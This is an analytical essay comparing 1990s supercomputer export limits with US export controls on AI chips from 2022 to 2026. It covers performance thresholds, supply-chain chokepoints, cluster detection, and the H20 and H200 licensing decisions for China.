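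Computer companies used this opening to lobby during the 1992 presidential campaign and throughout Clinton's first year, and Clinton had support from high-technology firms in California. A Sun Microsystems executive complained in June 1993 that American workstation makers were losing sales to Taiwanese and Korean firms, which were outside the allied controls. That autumn the administration proposed raising the definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS and said its reforms would let American firms compete freely in a $35 billion market. Stephen Bryen, an advocate of strict controls, warned that looser rules would spread weapons, but the administration largely ignored such critics.

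The allies also lost their veto over one another's sales when CoCom ended in 1994.

Johnston's own history also contains evidence for the technical explanation. He judged the controls effective until the mid to late 1980s, because early supercomputers were large and few and needed prolonged support from their makers. Other machines began to reach similar speeds before the Cold War ended, which made the controls harder to enforce. By 1993 the 195-MTOPS limit was restricting sales of workstations, which few people had regarded as supercomputers when the limit was set.

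The period after 1997 is a better test because the politics had changed. Congress had tightened the rules, the Cox Committee had attacked the administration, and the diversions were public knowledge. If weak political will had been the main cause, the limit should then have risen more slowly. Congressional resistance may help explain why it stayed at 7,000 until 1999, but the steepest increases followed, under presidents of both parties. The Bush administration more than doubled the limit in January 2002, less than four months after the September 11 attacks, when Americans were more worried about security than they had been for a decade.

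The end of the allied veto is an even weaker explanation. In the 1993 dispute over the joint limit, Japan held out for the lower figure, so the pressure to relax the limit came from Washington. GAO found in 1998 that restricted countries could buy very few comparable machines from suppliers outside the United States, which means foreign competitors were not forcing the Americans to raise it.

Politics does explain how carelessly the government relaxed the limits. Officials justified the 1999 increase by calling the computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO told Congress in February 2000 that no law or regulation defined either term. The administration had not said which security interests the controls were meant to protect, or how countries of concern could benefit from the computers. An administration that cared more about the controls could have answered those questions,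 made inspections a condition of sale, and tried to keep limiting the few hundred machines a year that clusters could not replace.

The limit could not have stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for long, because by 2004 that would have meant requiring export licenses for ordinary desktop computers. Advances in technology therefore seem to have been the main cause of the failure. Politics affected its timing and left the machines that were easiest to control less strictly controlled than they could have been.

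### Lessons for the AI controls

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, draws the most pessimistic lesson from the MTOPS limits. Buyers got around them by combining chips below the threshold, and officials had to keep revising the threshold as chips improved. The controls also gave China a reason to build its own chip industry, which he says now ranks third in production. He sees the same pattern in American restrictions on satellites, encryption and drones, where foreign firms developed substitutes and took sales from American companies. He expects the AI controls to strengthen China's chip and AI industries.

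This argument is somewhat inconsistent, because the MTOPS limit restrained Chinese buyers too little to have given them a strong reason to build their own chips, although the fear of stricter limits might have. China also had other reasons to want a chip industry. Lewis allows that a few controls have succeeded, such as those on designs for military jet engine parts, and he attributes this to their focus on the knowledge needed to make a product as much as on the product itself. The AI rules are more like those controls than the MTOPS limits were, because the AI rules also restrict chipmaking equipment and the help American engineers can give Chinese factories.

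Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, draw lessons from the whole history of CoCom. They argue that lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which makes enforcement harder and encourages allies to defect. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that were widely available. Controls also leak, and the Pentagon estimated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology, much of it by theft, cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The Soviet economy made poor use of what it acquired, whereas Chinese firms are good at absorbing and improving foreign technology.

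They also argue that export controls damage alliances. In the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told the firms to honor their contracts. The Soviet bloc then accounted for at most a tenth of the allies' trade, while China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Their evidence is stronger against a policy of denial than against one of preserving a lead. A lead of 4–6 years is still large in microelectronics, and they cite Philip Hanson's study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, which concluded that the CoCom embargo "probably" helped to delay Soviet military progress. They also quote an expert's estimate that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s, the reduced-performance chips that Nvidia made for China, to match 1,000 Nvidia H100s.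 If the two chips cost the same, *k* in the delay formula is about 3. With prices halving every two years, a firm on a fixed budget would be a little over three years behind.

CoCom is also an imperfect precedent because its lists covered a vast range of goods. The 1984 supercomputer agreement covered only a few machines from two countries, and Johnston says those controls worked as long as the machines were rare. Lind and Mastanduno accept that the most advanced chip technology is likewise concentrated in the United States and a few allies. Their warning about growing lists still applies, because the AI controls have expanded several times since 2022.

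The historians Krige and Daniels argue in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023) that controls work only if every producer of the technology complies. Wassenaar cannot ensure this, in their view, because its members, who include Russia, have such different aims. The United States must therefore threaten foreign companies directly, which risks reviving an old resentment of American "technological imperialism", a phrase from a 1984 internal memo at the British computer maker ICL. Krige and Daniels nevertheless expect that denying China the most sophisticated chips will probably open a wide gap in military technology, though they think nobody can predict how much it will affect civilian AI.

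Compliance by the main producers may be necessary, but the supercomputer case suggests that it isn't enough. They largely complied in the 1990s, and Japan wanted a stricter limit than the United States did. The limits failed anyway, because the restricted computers increasingly used the same processors that the producers were selling worldwide in ordinary machines.

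## How AI chips score on the 1995 tests

On the six factors that Goodman and colleagues listed in 1995, a single AI accelerator is harder to control than a workstation of that time, but a cluster of tens of thousands is much easier to control. Buyers build clusters from individual chips, so the controls work only if nobody can collect enough chips, a few at a time, without the sellers or authorities noticing.

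### From a suitcase to a building

Analysts worried about the portability of processors even before the 1995 study. *High-Performance Computing*, a paper by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, noted that tens or hundreds of microprocessors would fit in a suitcase. One of the Russian authors headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the weapons laboratory that later obtained the IBM computers.

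One version of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, comes on a card that weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so a traveler could carry a dozen. Larger units are less portable. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs 130 kilograms and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Its later GB200 NVL72 system puts 72 chips in a liquid-cooled rack that weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts. The buyer needs pumps, pipes and a heavy electricity supply to run it.

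A cluster of 50,000 H100s would need 6,250 such servers, which would weigh about 800 tonnes and draw up to 64 megawatts, not counting the cooling plant. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $1.25 billion, over a hundred times the price of the $10 million supercomputers that were easiest to control in 1995.

The AI figures in this table date from 2023 to 2025.

| Factor | 1990s figure | AI hardware | Controlling one chip | Controlling a 50,000-chip cluster |
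|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Tens or hundreds of processors to a suitcase | Card 1.2 kg; 8-chip server 130 kg; 72-chip rack about 1.4 tonnes | Hard | Easy |
| Age | Large resale markets 2–3 years after launch | Cloud companies write off servers over 5–6 years | Hard once resold | Fairly easy |
| Scalability | Owners could expand a machine from 2 processors to 18 | Most servers hold a fixed 8 chips, but owners can link servers | Hard | Fairly easy |
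| Units in the field | Tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand | 3.85 million data-center GPUs shipped in 2023 | Hard | Easy |
| Dealer network | Digital Equipment sold every model through dealers and resellers | Server makers and distributors resell many of Nvidia's chips | Hard | Fairly easy |
| Entry price | Below $500,000, many departments could buy on their own authority | $25,000–40,000 a chip; about $3 million a rack | Hard | Easy |

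The gap between the two levels is widest for the number of units. The 1995 study's researchers had earlier judged IBM's RS/6000 workstation hard to control when fewer than 100,000 were installed, and customers worldwide bought about 500,000 workstations of all makes a year. TechInsights, a research firm, counted 3.85 million data-center GPUs shipped in 2023, nearly eight times the annual workstation sales, although its count included models much weaker than the H100. In October 2025 Nvidia reported shipping six million processors of its newer Blackwell generation in four quarters, or about three million packages, since it counts each package as two processors.

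Yet even if every GPU shipped in 2023 had gone into a cluster of 50,000, there would have been only 77 clusters. That is well below 200, the lowest number at which any vendor in the 1995 study expected trouble keeping track.

Eight-chip servers and 72-chip racks also fall on opposite sides of the 1995 price threshold. That threshold was $500,000, the amount a university department could spend on its own authority, which is about $1 million today after inflation. An eight-chip server costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so many companies and universities can buy one without attracting attention. A 72-chip rack costs about three times the inflation-adjusted threshold. Nvidia's move toward selling whole racks therefore makes its newest products easier to control, although it still sells eight-chip systems.

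Nvidia often does not know where its chips end up. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of its revenue, but that category includes server makers and distributors. Like Digital Equipment in the 1990s, Nvidia knows about the first sale but not necessarily later ones. A buyer who wants 50,000 chips is harder to overlook because an order that large affects other customers' delivery dates.

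AI chips do somewhat better on age than the 1990s workstations did. Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, so the H100s they bought in 2023 may not reach the resale market in large numbers until about 2028. The workstations reached it in half the time. Once AI chips are resold, however, they become hard to control, as the workstations did. Traders already openly sell secondhand V100s, data-center accelerators from 2017, and no manufacturer tracks them from owner to owner.

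### Assembling a cluster from small purchases

The owner of a 1995 multiprocessor could evade the limit by inserting more processor boards. An AI server usually comes with all eight of its accelerator slots filled, so its owner can't secretly expand it to sixteen. But the owner can buy more servers and link them, and the hardware doesn't limit how many.

Goodman and colleagues offered the useful rule that a collection of computers is as controllable as its most controllable component. The workstation clusters of 1995 had no controllable component, but the large parallel machines Intel sold at the time did. According to the earlier paper with the Russian specialists, their processors, memory and disks were commercial parts, but the chips that routed messages between processors were Intel's own and would have been the hardest part to acquire. Intel had installed only a little over 300 of these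 machines.

Software protected the Intel machines too. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the programs that managed them, and without those programs the hardware was "all but useless". AI chips largely lack this protection, because Nvidia lets anyone download the software that runs its accelerators and the most popular programs for training models are free.

The accelerator is now the most controllable component of an AI cluster. Nvidia's accelerators exchange data within a server or rack over its proprietary NVLink connections, and a 72-chip rack also needs Nvidia's switches. But a buyer can connect racks with Ethernet equipment from several manufacturers, so restricting network equipment would make a secret cluster slower but would not stop anyone from building it.

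A government could instead cap the size of a cluster by physically limiting how accelerators connect to one another, an option that Sastry and colleagues list. The American and Russian specialists had considered a similar idea for the transputer, a British microprocessor with communication links built into the chip. Several hundred transputers could work together with little extra equipment, and disabling the links was impractical. The specialists suggested special boards on which the links stopped before the edge, so that processors could not communicate across boards. However, the manufacturer had already made over a million transputers, and the boards could not have restricted those already in circulation. A networking limit on new accelerators would likewise leave existing ones unrestricted.

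### Chokepoints in the supply chain

Very few companies handle an AI chip before it goes on sale, which is the main reason to expect AI chip controls to work better than the supercomputer controls of the 1990s.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | About 98% of data-center GPUs shipped in 2023 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC; Samsung | Taiwan, where TSMC is based, had 92% of world capacity below 10 nanometers in 2019 |
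| Most advanced lithography | ASML | 100% of extreme ultraviolet machines |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Most leading accelerators |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix; Micron; Samsung | 62%, 21% and 17% in mid-2025 |
| Networking | Nvidia within the rack; Nvidia, Broadcom and others between racks | All NVLink equipment from Nvidia; Ethernet divided among several firms |

Nvidia's 98 percent share overstates its hold on chip design because it counts only GPUs. Google and Amazon design other kinds of accelerators for their own data centers. Competition among GPU makers is also growing. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best data-center GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year. It finds that AMD and Intel have narrowed Nvidia's performance lead, though not by enough to threaten its dominance.

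More competition in chip design might not weaken the controls much, because AMD and Google also depend on TSMC to make their most advanced chips. A rule that binds TSMC therefore covers designers that a rule aimed at Nvidia would miss. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's first data-center GPUs used standard manufacturing processes, while recent ones use a TSMC process tailored to Nvidia's chips. Moving those chips to another manufacturer would therefore mean redesigning them.

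TSMC in turn depends on lithography, the step that prints a circuit's pattern onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that do this with extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows the finest patterns. Older machines that use longer wavelengths can still make fairly advanced chips, but they have to print some layers in several passes, which costs more and produces more faulty chips. ASML's monopoly therefore makes leading-edge production harder for a rival, but not impossible.

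Lithography machines can print only a certain area at a time, which limits the size of each piece of silicon. Nvidia's chips had grown close to that limit, and since 2024 the company has joined two pieces to make one accelerator. Advanced packaging connects such pieces to each other and to the memory beside them. TSMC does most of this work for the leading accelerators, and a shortage of packaging capacity held back Nvidia's output in 2023 and 2024.

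Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The market research firm Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's share of shipments at 62 percent in the second quarter of 2025. HBM has become more important because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took over three years to double. A rival would therefore need HBM as well as fast processors.

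These suppliers are in a few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so only a few governments have to agree. But the controls depend heavily on each of them. If the Dutch government allowed ASML to sell its best machines to China, no other country could make up for it.

### Detectable, excludable and quantifiable

Sastry and colleagues base their case for controlling hardware on four properties of computing power. It is detectable, because large-scale AI needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity in one place. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a physical chip from a buyer. It is quantifiable, because people can easily measure, report and verify it. Its supply chain is also concentrated.

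In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) examined how well engineers could turn such claims into working controls. Electricity use can reveal a large cluster, and infrared images can show the heat from an undeclared data center. But power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

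Other signals can help, such as network traffic and how busy each chip is. Programs that combine them have recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But those tests used data from a cooperative operator, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against users who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a user spreads training over several cloud providers.

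Detection becomes harder as the computing needed for a given model falls. BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, about as much as fifteen eight-chip H100 servers or little more than one 72-chip rack. Inspectors looking for 64-megawatt sites would have no reason to notice it. They could find the largest clusters, but they could not tell from outside whether the chips in a large Chinese data center were American, Chinese or smuggled.

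Like AI chips, the personal computers of the 1990s were excludable, because they were physical objects that a seller could refuse to hand over. But refusing one buyer achieved little when thousands of other people could resell the same product. The success of export controls depends on whether exclusion lasts after the sale. According to Ansari, the controls rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip, spot diversion through third countries and stop buyers from renting equivalent computing elsewhere. The controls provide no means of doing any of this.

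A chip's performance is easy to quantify, although the number depends on the type of arithmetic. A 2023 American executive order, revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second if their networks were also fast enough. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The threshold was therefore about 100,000 H100s if measured in 16-bit operations, or 50,000 if measured in 8-bit operations.

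A chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100, 16-bit arithmetic gives about 990 × 16 and 8-bit arithmetic about 1,980 × 8, both roughly 15,840. TPP is a better measure in this respect than the MTOPS rating was for computers, but like MTOPS, it measures a machine's capacity and not how its owner has used it.

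Verifying actual use is much harder. Ansari points out that the European Union's AI law and the American executive order both relied on developers to report their own training compute, with no independent technical check. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

A more secure proposal is to scatter 10,000 small circuits across each chip, which would let the chip work only while its owner had a valid license. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Controls that depend on these circuits would therefore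 take at least five and a half years to become effective, and would not cover chips sold earlier.

Detectability is the most useful of the three properties for export controls, but it applies mainly to very large clusters. The case for AI controls therefore depends heavily on the concentrated supply chain.

### Why concentration did not help in the 1990s

In 1995, American companies or foreign firms licensed to use their designs made all the leading microprocessors except the transputer. Goodman and colleagues attributed this to the billions of dollars and expertise a competitor would have needed. In that sense, the industry was as concentrated as AI chip design is today. Yet they judged machines built from those microprocessors uncontrollable.

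The restricted countries could not replace the chips with their own. Soviet and Russian factories had never reliably mass-produced a chip of more than about 30,000 transistors, while Western ones were putting well over a million on a microprocessor. They had not made a single-chip processor as complex as Intel's 386, introduced in 1985. Russian engineers could still use advanced Western processors. Kvant, a Russian research institute, built a system from 32 of Intel's i860 processors and reportedly planned to double it. Chinese designers usually adopted new chips after a long delay, but Tsinghua University in Beijing built a machine around the latest transputer, the T9000.

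Concentrated production did not help because a product can spread widely after it is sold, even if few companies make it. Intel had few competitors, but it sold its processors to computer makers around the world, who resold them through many dealers. Governments could not deny those processors to weapons laboratories without restricting them for everyone else.

### What differs for AI chips

Accelerators differ more from ordinary products than 1990s microprocessors did. Data-center accelerators such as the H100 use HBM, while consumer graphics cards use cheaper, slower memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that Nvidia's best accelerator of 2025 cost almost five times as much as the top server processors from Intel and AMD. A government can restrict accelerators without restricting office computers, although some buyers use consumer graphics cards as substitutes.

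The earlier paper with the Russian specialists argued that custom parts were easier to control than standard ones because manufacturers made fewer of them, distributed them less widely and left buyers with no easy substitute. Accelerators are fairly hard to substitute, but manufacturers ship millions a year, and only the largest systems have limited distribution.

The other important difference is that concentration now extends to the factories, their machines and the memory. In the 1990s, controls on finished computers did not stop a rival from assembling its own from Western processors. Controls on ASML's machines and on HBM make it harder for a rival to produce accelerators at all. This helps keep down the lower bound of controllability, which depends partly on what the restricted countries can build for themselves. Chinese chipmakers are trying to overcome those controls. Ansari thinks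 the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls possible is getting shorter, and that the more secure mechanisms may take about that long to develop.

Upstream controls do not prevent diversion. If TSMC makes a chip for Nvidia and a distributor sells it to a company that smuggles it into China, ASML's monopoly makes no difference. Limited supply helps a little. Manufacturers can't increase production quickly, so while customers are waiting, Nvidia can refuse a suspicious order and sell the chips to someone else. It has less incentive to refuse when supply catches up.

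Market concentration may also make the rules harder to maintain. Computer companies successfully lobbied for higher limits in the 1990s, when many firms shared the market. Most of the revenue from AI chips now goes to Nvidia, which investors valued at about $4.5 trillion in early 2026. A company that large has a strong reason to oppose export limits and ample money to lobby against them.

The high price of accelerators makes it more practical to track them individually. Suppose, for illustration, that confirming one processor's location costs $100 a year. That is 5 percent of the price of a $2,000 personal computer, but only 0.4 percent of the price of a $25,000 accelerator. Tracking four million accelerators would cost $400 million a year, which a government or manufacturer could afford, provided it had a reliable way to check each chip. The 1995 study's limit of 200 to several thousand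 units reflected what vendors could afford to monitor with customer records and service visits. An automatic location check, like the one the proposed Chip Security Act would require, could raise that limit considerably.

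## Changes to the AI chip rules since 2022

The supercomputer limit rose about 970-fold between 1991 and 2002. The main AI chip limit, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, has not changed since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set it in October 2022. Nvidia's best chip of 2025, the B300, has a TPP almost twelve times the limit. BIS has changed nearly everything else, including which other chip features it measures, which countries the rules cover and how readily it grants licenses. Chip designers worked around the early versions of the rules, and later governments changed their minds about how strict to be.

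### TPP and performance density

TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. If a chip handles several bit lengths, officials use whichever gives the highest TPP. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, officials ignore the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for data in which half the numbers are zeros.

The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or about 5,000. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The A100 covers 826 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 6.

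The figures below follow from the manufacturer's published specifications. Speeds are in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 900 | 4,800 |
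| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,280 | 8.7 | 64 | 1,008 |

### Chips designed to fit under the limits

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB/s. The A100 barely met both conditions. Nvidia responded within about a month by announcing the A800, an A100 with slower links, and later sold the H800, an H100 modified in the same way. Both could be sold to China without a license, although the H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold.

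Slow connections between chips hinder the training of large models less than regulators assumed when they wrote the link condition, because programmers can schedule much of the data exchange to happen while the chips are calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly compensated for the H800's slower links in this way when it trained on a few thousand of the chips. The earlier expert estimate that matching 1,000 H100s might take 3,000 H800s was probably too high for AI training, since even a job that only exchanged data would take just 2.25 times as long on the H800's links.

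In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition and added performance density. A limit on TPP alone invites a manufacturer to sell a powerful chip in pieces. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,960, safely under 4,800, and the buyer could connect them again. Each quarter would still have a density of 19.5, however, because cutting a chip reduces its TPP and its area equally. For chips meant for data centers, the thresholds are:

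| TPP | Density at which the controls apply |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Below 1,600 | None |

A manufacturer can still stay below the density limits by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, but this is expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 would need about 3,000 square millimeters of silicon to stay below a density of 1.6, nearly four times the area of an H100.

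Nvidia designed three more chips for China. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. The L20 has a density of about 3.14, just under 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, just under 1,600.

The 2023 rule also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming card that the 2022 rule had exempted because of its slow links. Nvidia cut the card's computing performance by about a tenth to make a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

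### What the H20 kept

The H20 can do only 15 percent as much arithmetic as the H100, but it has 20 percent more memory and moves data in and out of it 20 percent faster. Memory speed matters when a finished model is producing text, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each word or part of a word. With 16-bit weights, it performs about one operation per byte read for each user it is serving. The H20 can perform 37 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so, ignoring other memory traffic, memory speed limits it until it is serving about 37 users at once. With fewer users, it should be slightly faster than an H100, which American companies could not sell to China.

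Goodman and colleagues had criticized MTOPS for leaving out memory, and TPP also leaves it out. In December 2024 BIS began requiring a license to export stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter of package area. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the older HBM2 generally remains exportable, but later generations do not. The rule does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, but Chinese chipmakers lost a source of memory for their own accelerators.

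### The country framework

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The rule exempted 18 close allies from most restrictions and continued to bar sales to China. Most other countries could each import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with more available under special authorizations.

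The tiers resembled those of 1996, but the new limits mostly applied to the chips' combined total processing performance (TPP) rather than to each machine. That would have addressed the clustering problem, because connecting chips doesn't change their combined TPP. Officials would also have had to count chips accurately in more than a hundred countries.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to protests from industry and American allies. No replacement appeared for a year and a half (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). The rule's end is evidence that worldwide caps are politically difficult, but the caps were never tested, so it shows little about whether they can be enforced.

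The framework also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced AI models. BIS removed those controls in November 2026, but by then the government had already tried another way to regulate models as well as hardware, by restricting foreign access to them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a June 2026 directive that required the AI developer Anthropic to get licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

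### The H20, B30A and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The order also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds, so officials had begun to restrict the features that made the H20 useful. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

In July the administration reversed itself and promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology. Officials then proposed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators responded in August by steering state-backed buyers away from the H20, and many of those buyers canceled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

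Nvidia next wanted to sell the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chips. The White House refused in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that the B30A would be more than twice as powerful as the best chip from Huawei, China's leading designer of accelerators. The administration had earlier hinted that it might allow a Blackwell chip 30 to 50 percent weaker. A chip that much weaker than the B300 would still have had a TPP of roughly 28,000 to 39,000.

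A month later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 matches the H100, which had been off limits since 2022, in arithmetic performance and has faster memory. Its TPP equals that of the H800, so the decision restored the ceiling on arithmetic performance that had applied before October 2023. Chinese buyers would now also get the full link speed.

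The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Exporters still need a license for every H200 they send to China. BIS had previously reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would normally refuse them. It now considers them case by case if they meet these conditions:

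- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and was already on sale in the United States.
- Shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use at home.
- The sale neither delays American orders nor takes factory capacity from them.
- An independent American laboratory checks the performance of a sample from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer screens its customers and blocks unauthorized remote use, and the applicant lists remote users from China and seven other places.

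TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial still applies to the same chips shipped to China from anywhere else. So the chips go to an American laboratory first, and the US government collects its 25 percent as an import duty when they arrive.

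### What the rules allow in late 2026

BIS's November 2026 rule replaced the country framework with licenses for particular destinations and data centers. Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describe its main provisions, and neither law firm mentions any change to the January policy on the H200. The principal requirements are now these:

| Export | Position in late 2026 |
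|---|---|
| H200-class chips from the United States to buyers in China | License, case by case |
| H200-class chips to China from another country, or to a Chinese company's site elsewhere | License, presumption of denial |
| Faster chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, to China | License, presumption of denial |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | License, except for qualifying American companies |
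| Advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates | License, except for preapproved organizations |
| Advanced chips to a data center anywhere that supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | License |

The last threshold equals about 760 H100s. Like the abandoned country caps, it limits a total rather than the speed of each chip.

Permission to sell H200s led to few deliveries at first. Six months after the rule took effect, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" to China, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that his assessment included Hong Kong.

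By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James 2026) reported that the American licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export purposes, so both governments' rules might allow Chinese companies to keep the chips there.

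Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

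These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 H200s, less than a sixth of the 600,000 supposedly in storage, and some of that revenue came from other chips. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sales. Confirmed deliveries to the mainland amount to tens of thousands.

### The argument over selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Developers are reluctant to rewrite software built for Nvidia's chips, so sales today could preserve Nvidia's position later. Developers who can't buy from Nvidia have to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and Huawei's growing sales then pay for better ones. After Trump reaffirmed the Blackwell ban, Huang predicted that China would win the AI race, partly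 because subsidized electricity lets Chinese companies tolerate less efficient domestic chips. He also had a commercial motive, since he had estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips would reach $50 billion by 2026.

Some evidence supports Huang's argument. Chinese companies stepped up work on their own accelerators after 2022, and officials in Washington came to think that limited sales might slow that effort. A manager at the Chinese cloud provider SuperCloud told Reuters in December 2025 that leading Chinese models still depended on Nvidia chips for training. This supports his claim that there was a dependence worth preserving, but it also shows that the dependence had survived three years of restrictions and that the H200 would relieve a shortage at the most advanced Chinese developers.

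Tang and Tran (2026) argue against the sales in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. They cite an estimate that the volume cap would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese manufacturers expected to make in 2026. They also doubt that the United States can check what happens to the chips after delivery, since buyers can redirect them or act through shell companies.

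Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarizes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, an approved buyer whose listed address was an empty building and whose owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions. This suggests that officials approved the company without establishing who was behind it, though it doesn't prove diversion. The new rules also leave much of the later screening to the buyers themselves.

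Tang and Tran also object that sales will not keep China dependent, because the Chinese government decides how many foreign chips to admit. Beijing had reportedly made some import approvals conditional on buying Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Its later refusal to admit most of the H200s strongly supports their view. Because of that refusal, the surge in Chinese computing they feared had not happened by November.

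Unrestricted H200 sales would have considerably shortened the delay imposed by the controls. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 provided 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. If those ratios are used as *k* in the delay formula and prices halve every two years, a buyer limited to legal chips would have been 4.7 years behind with the H20 and 2.7 with the H200, or 3.4 with the H200 if it paid the whole 25 percent duty. The B300's lead is smaller in some kinds of work, because it reaches its highest TPP only on 4-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers it is about 2.3 times as fast as the H200.

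Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade. It also argues that Washington's reversals make planning difficult for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. This is a serious problem for controls that need those governments' help, because an ally is less likely to give up sales to China if Washington may approve similar sales by US companies a few months later.

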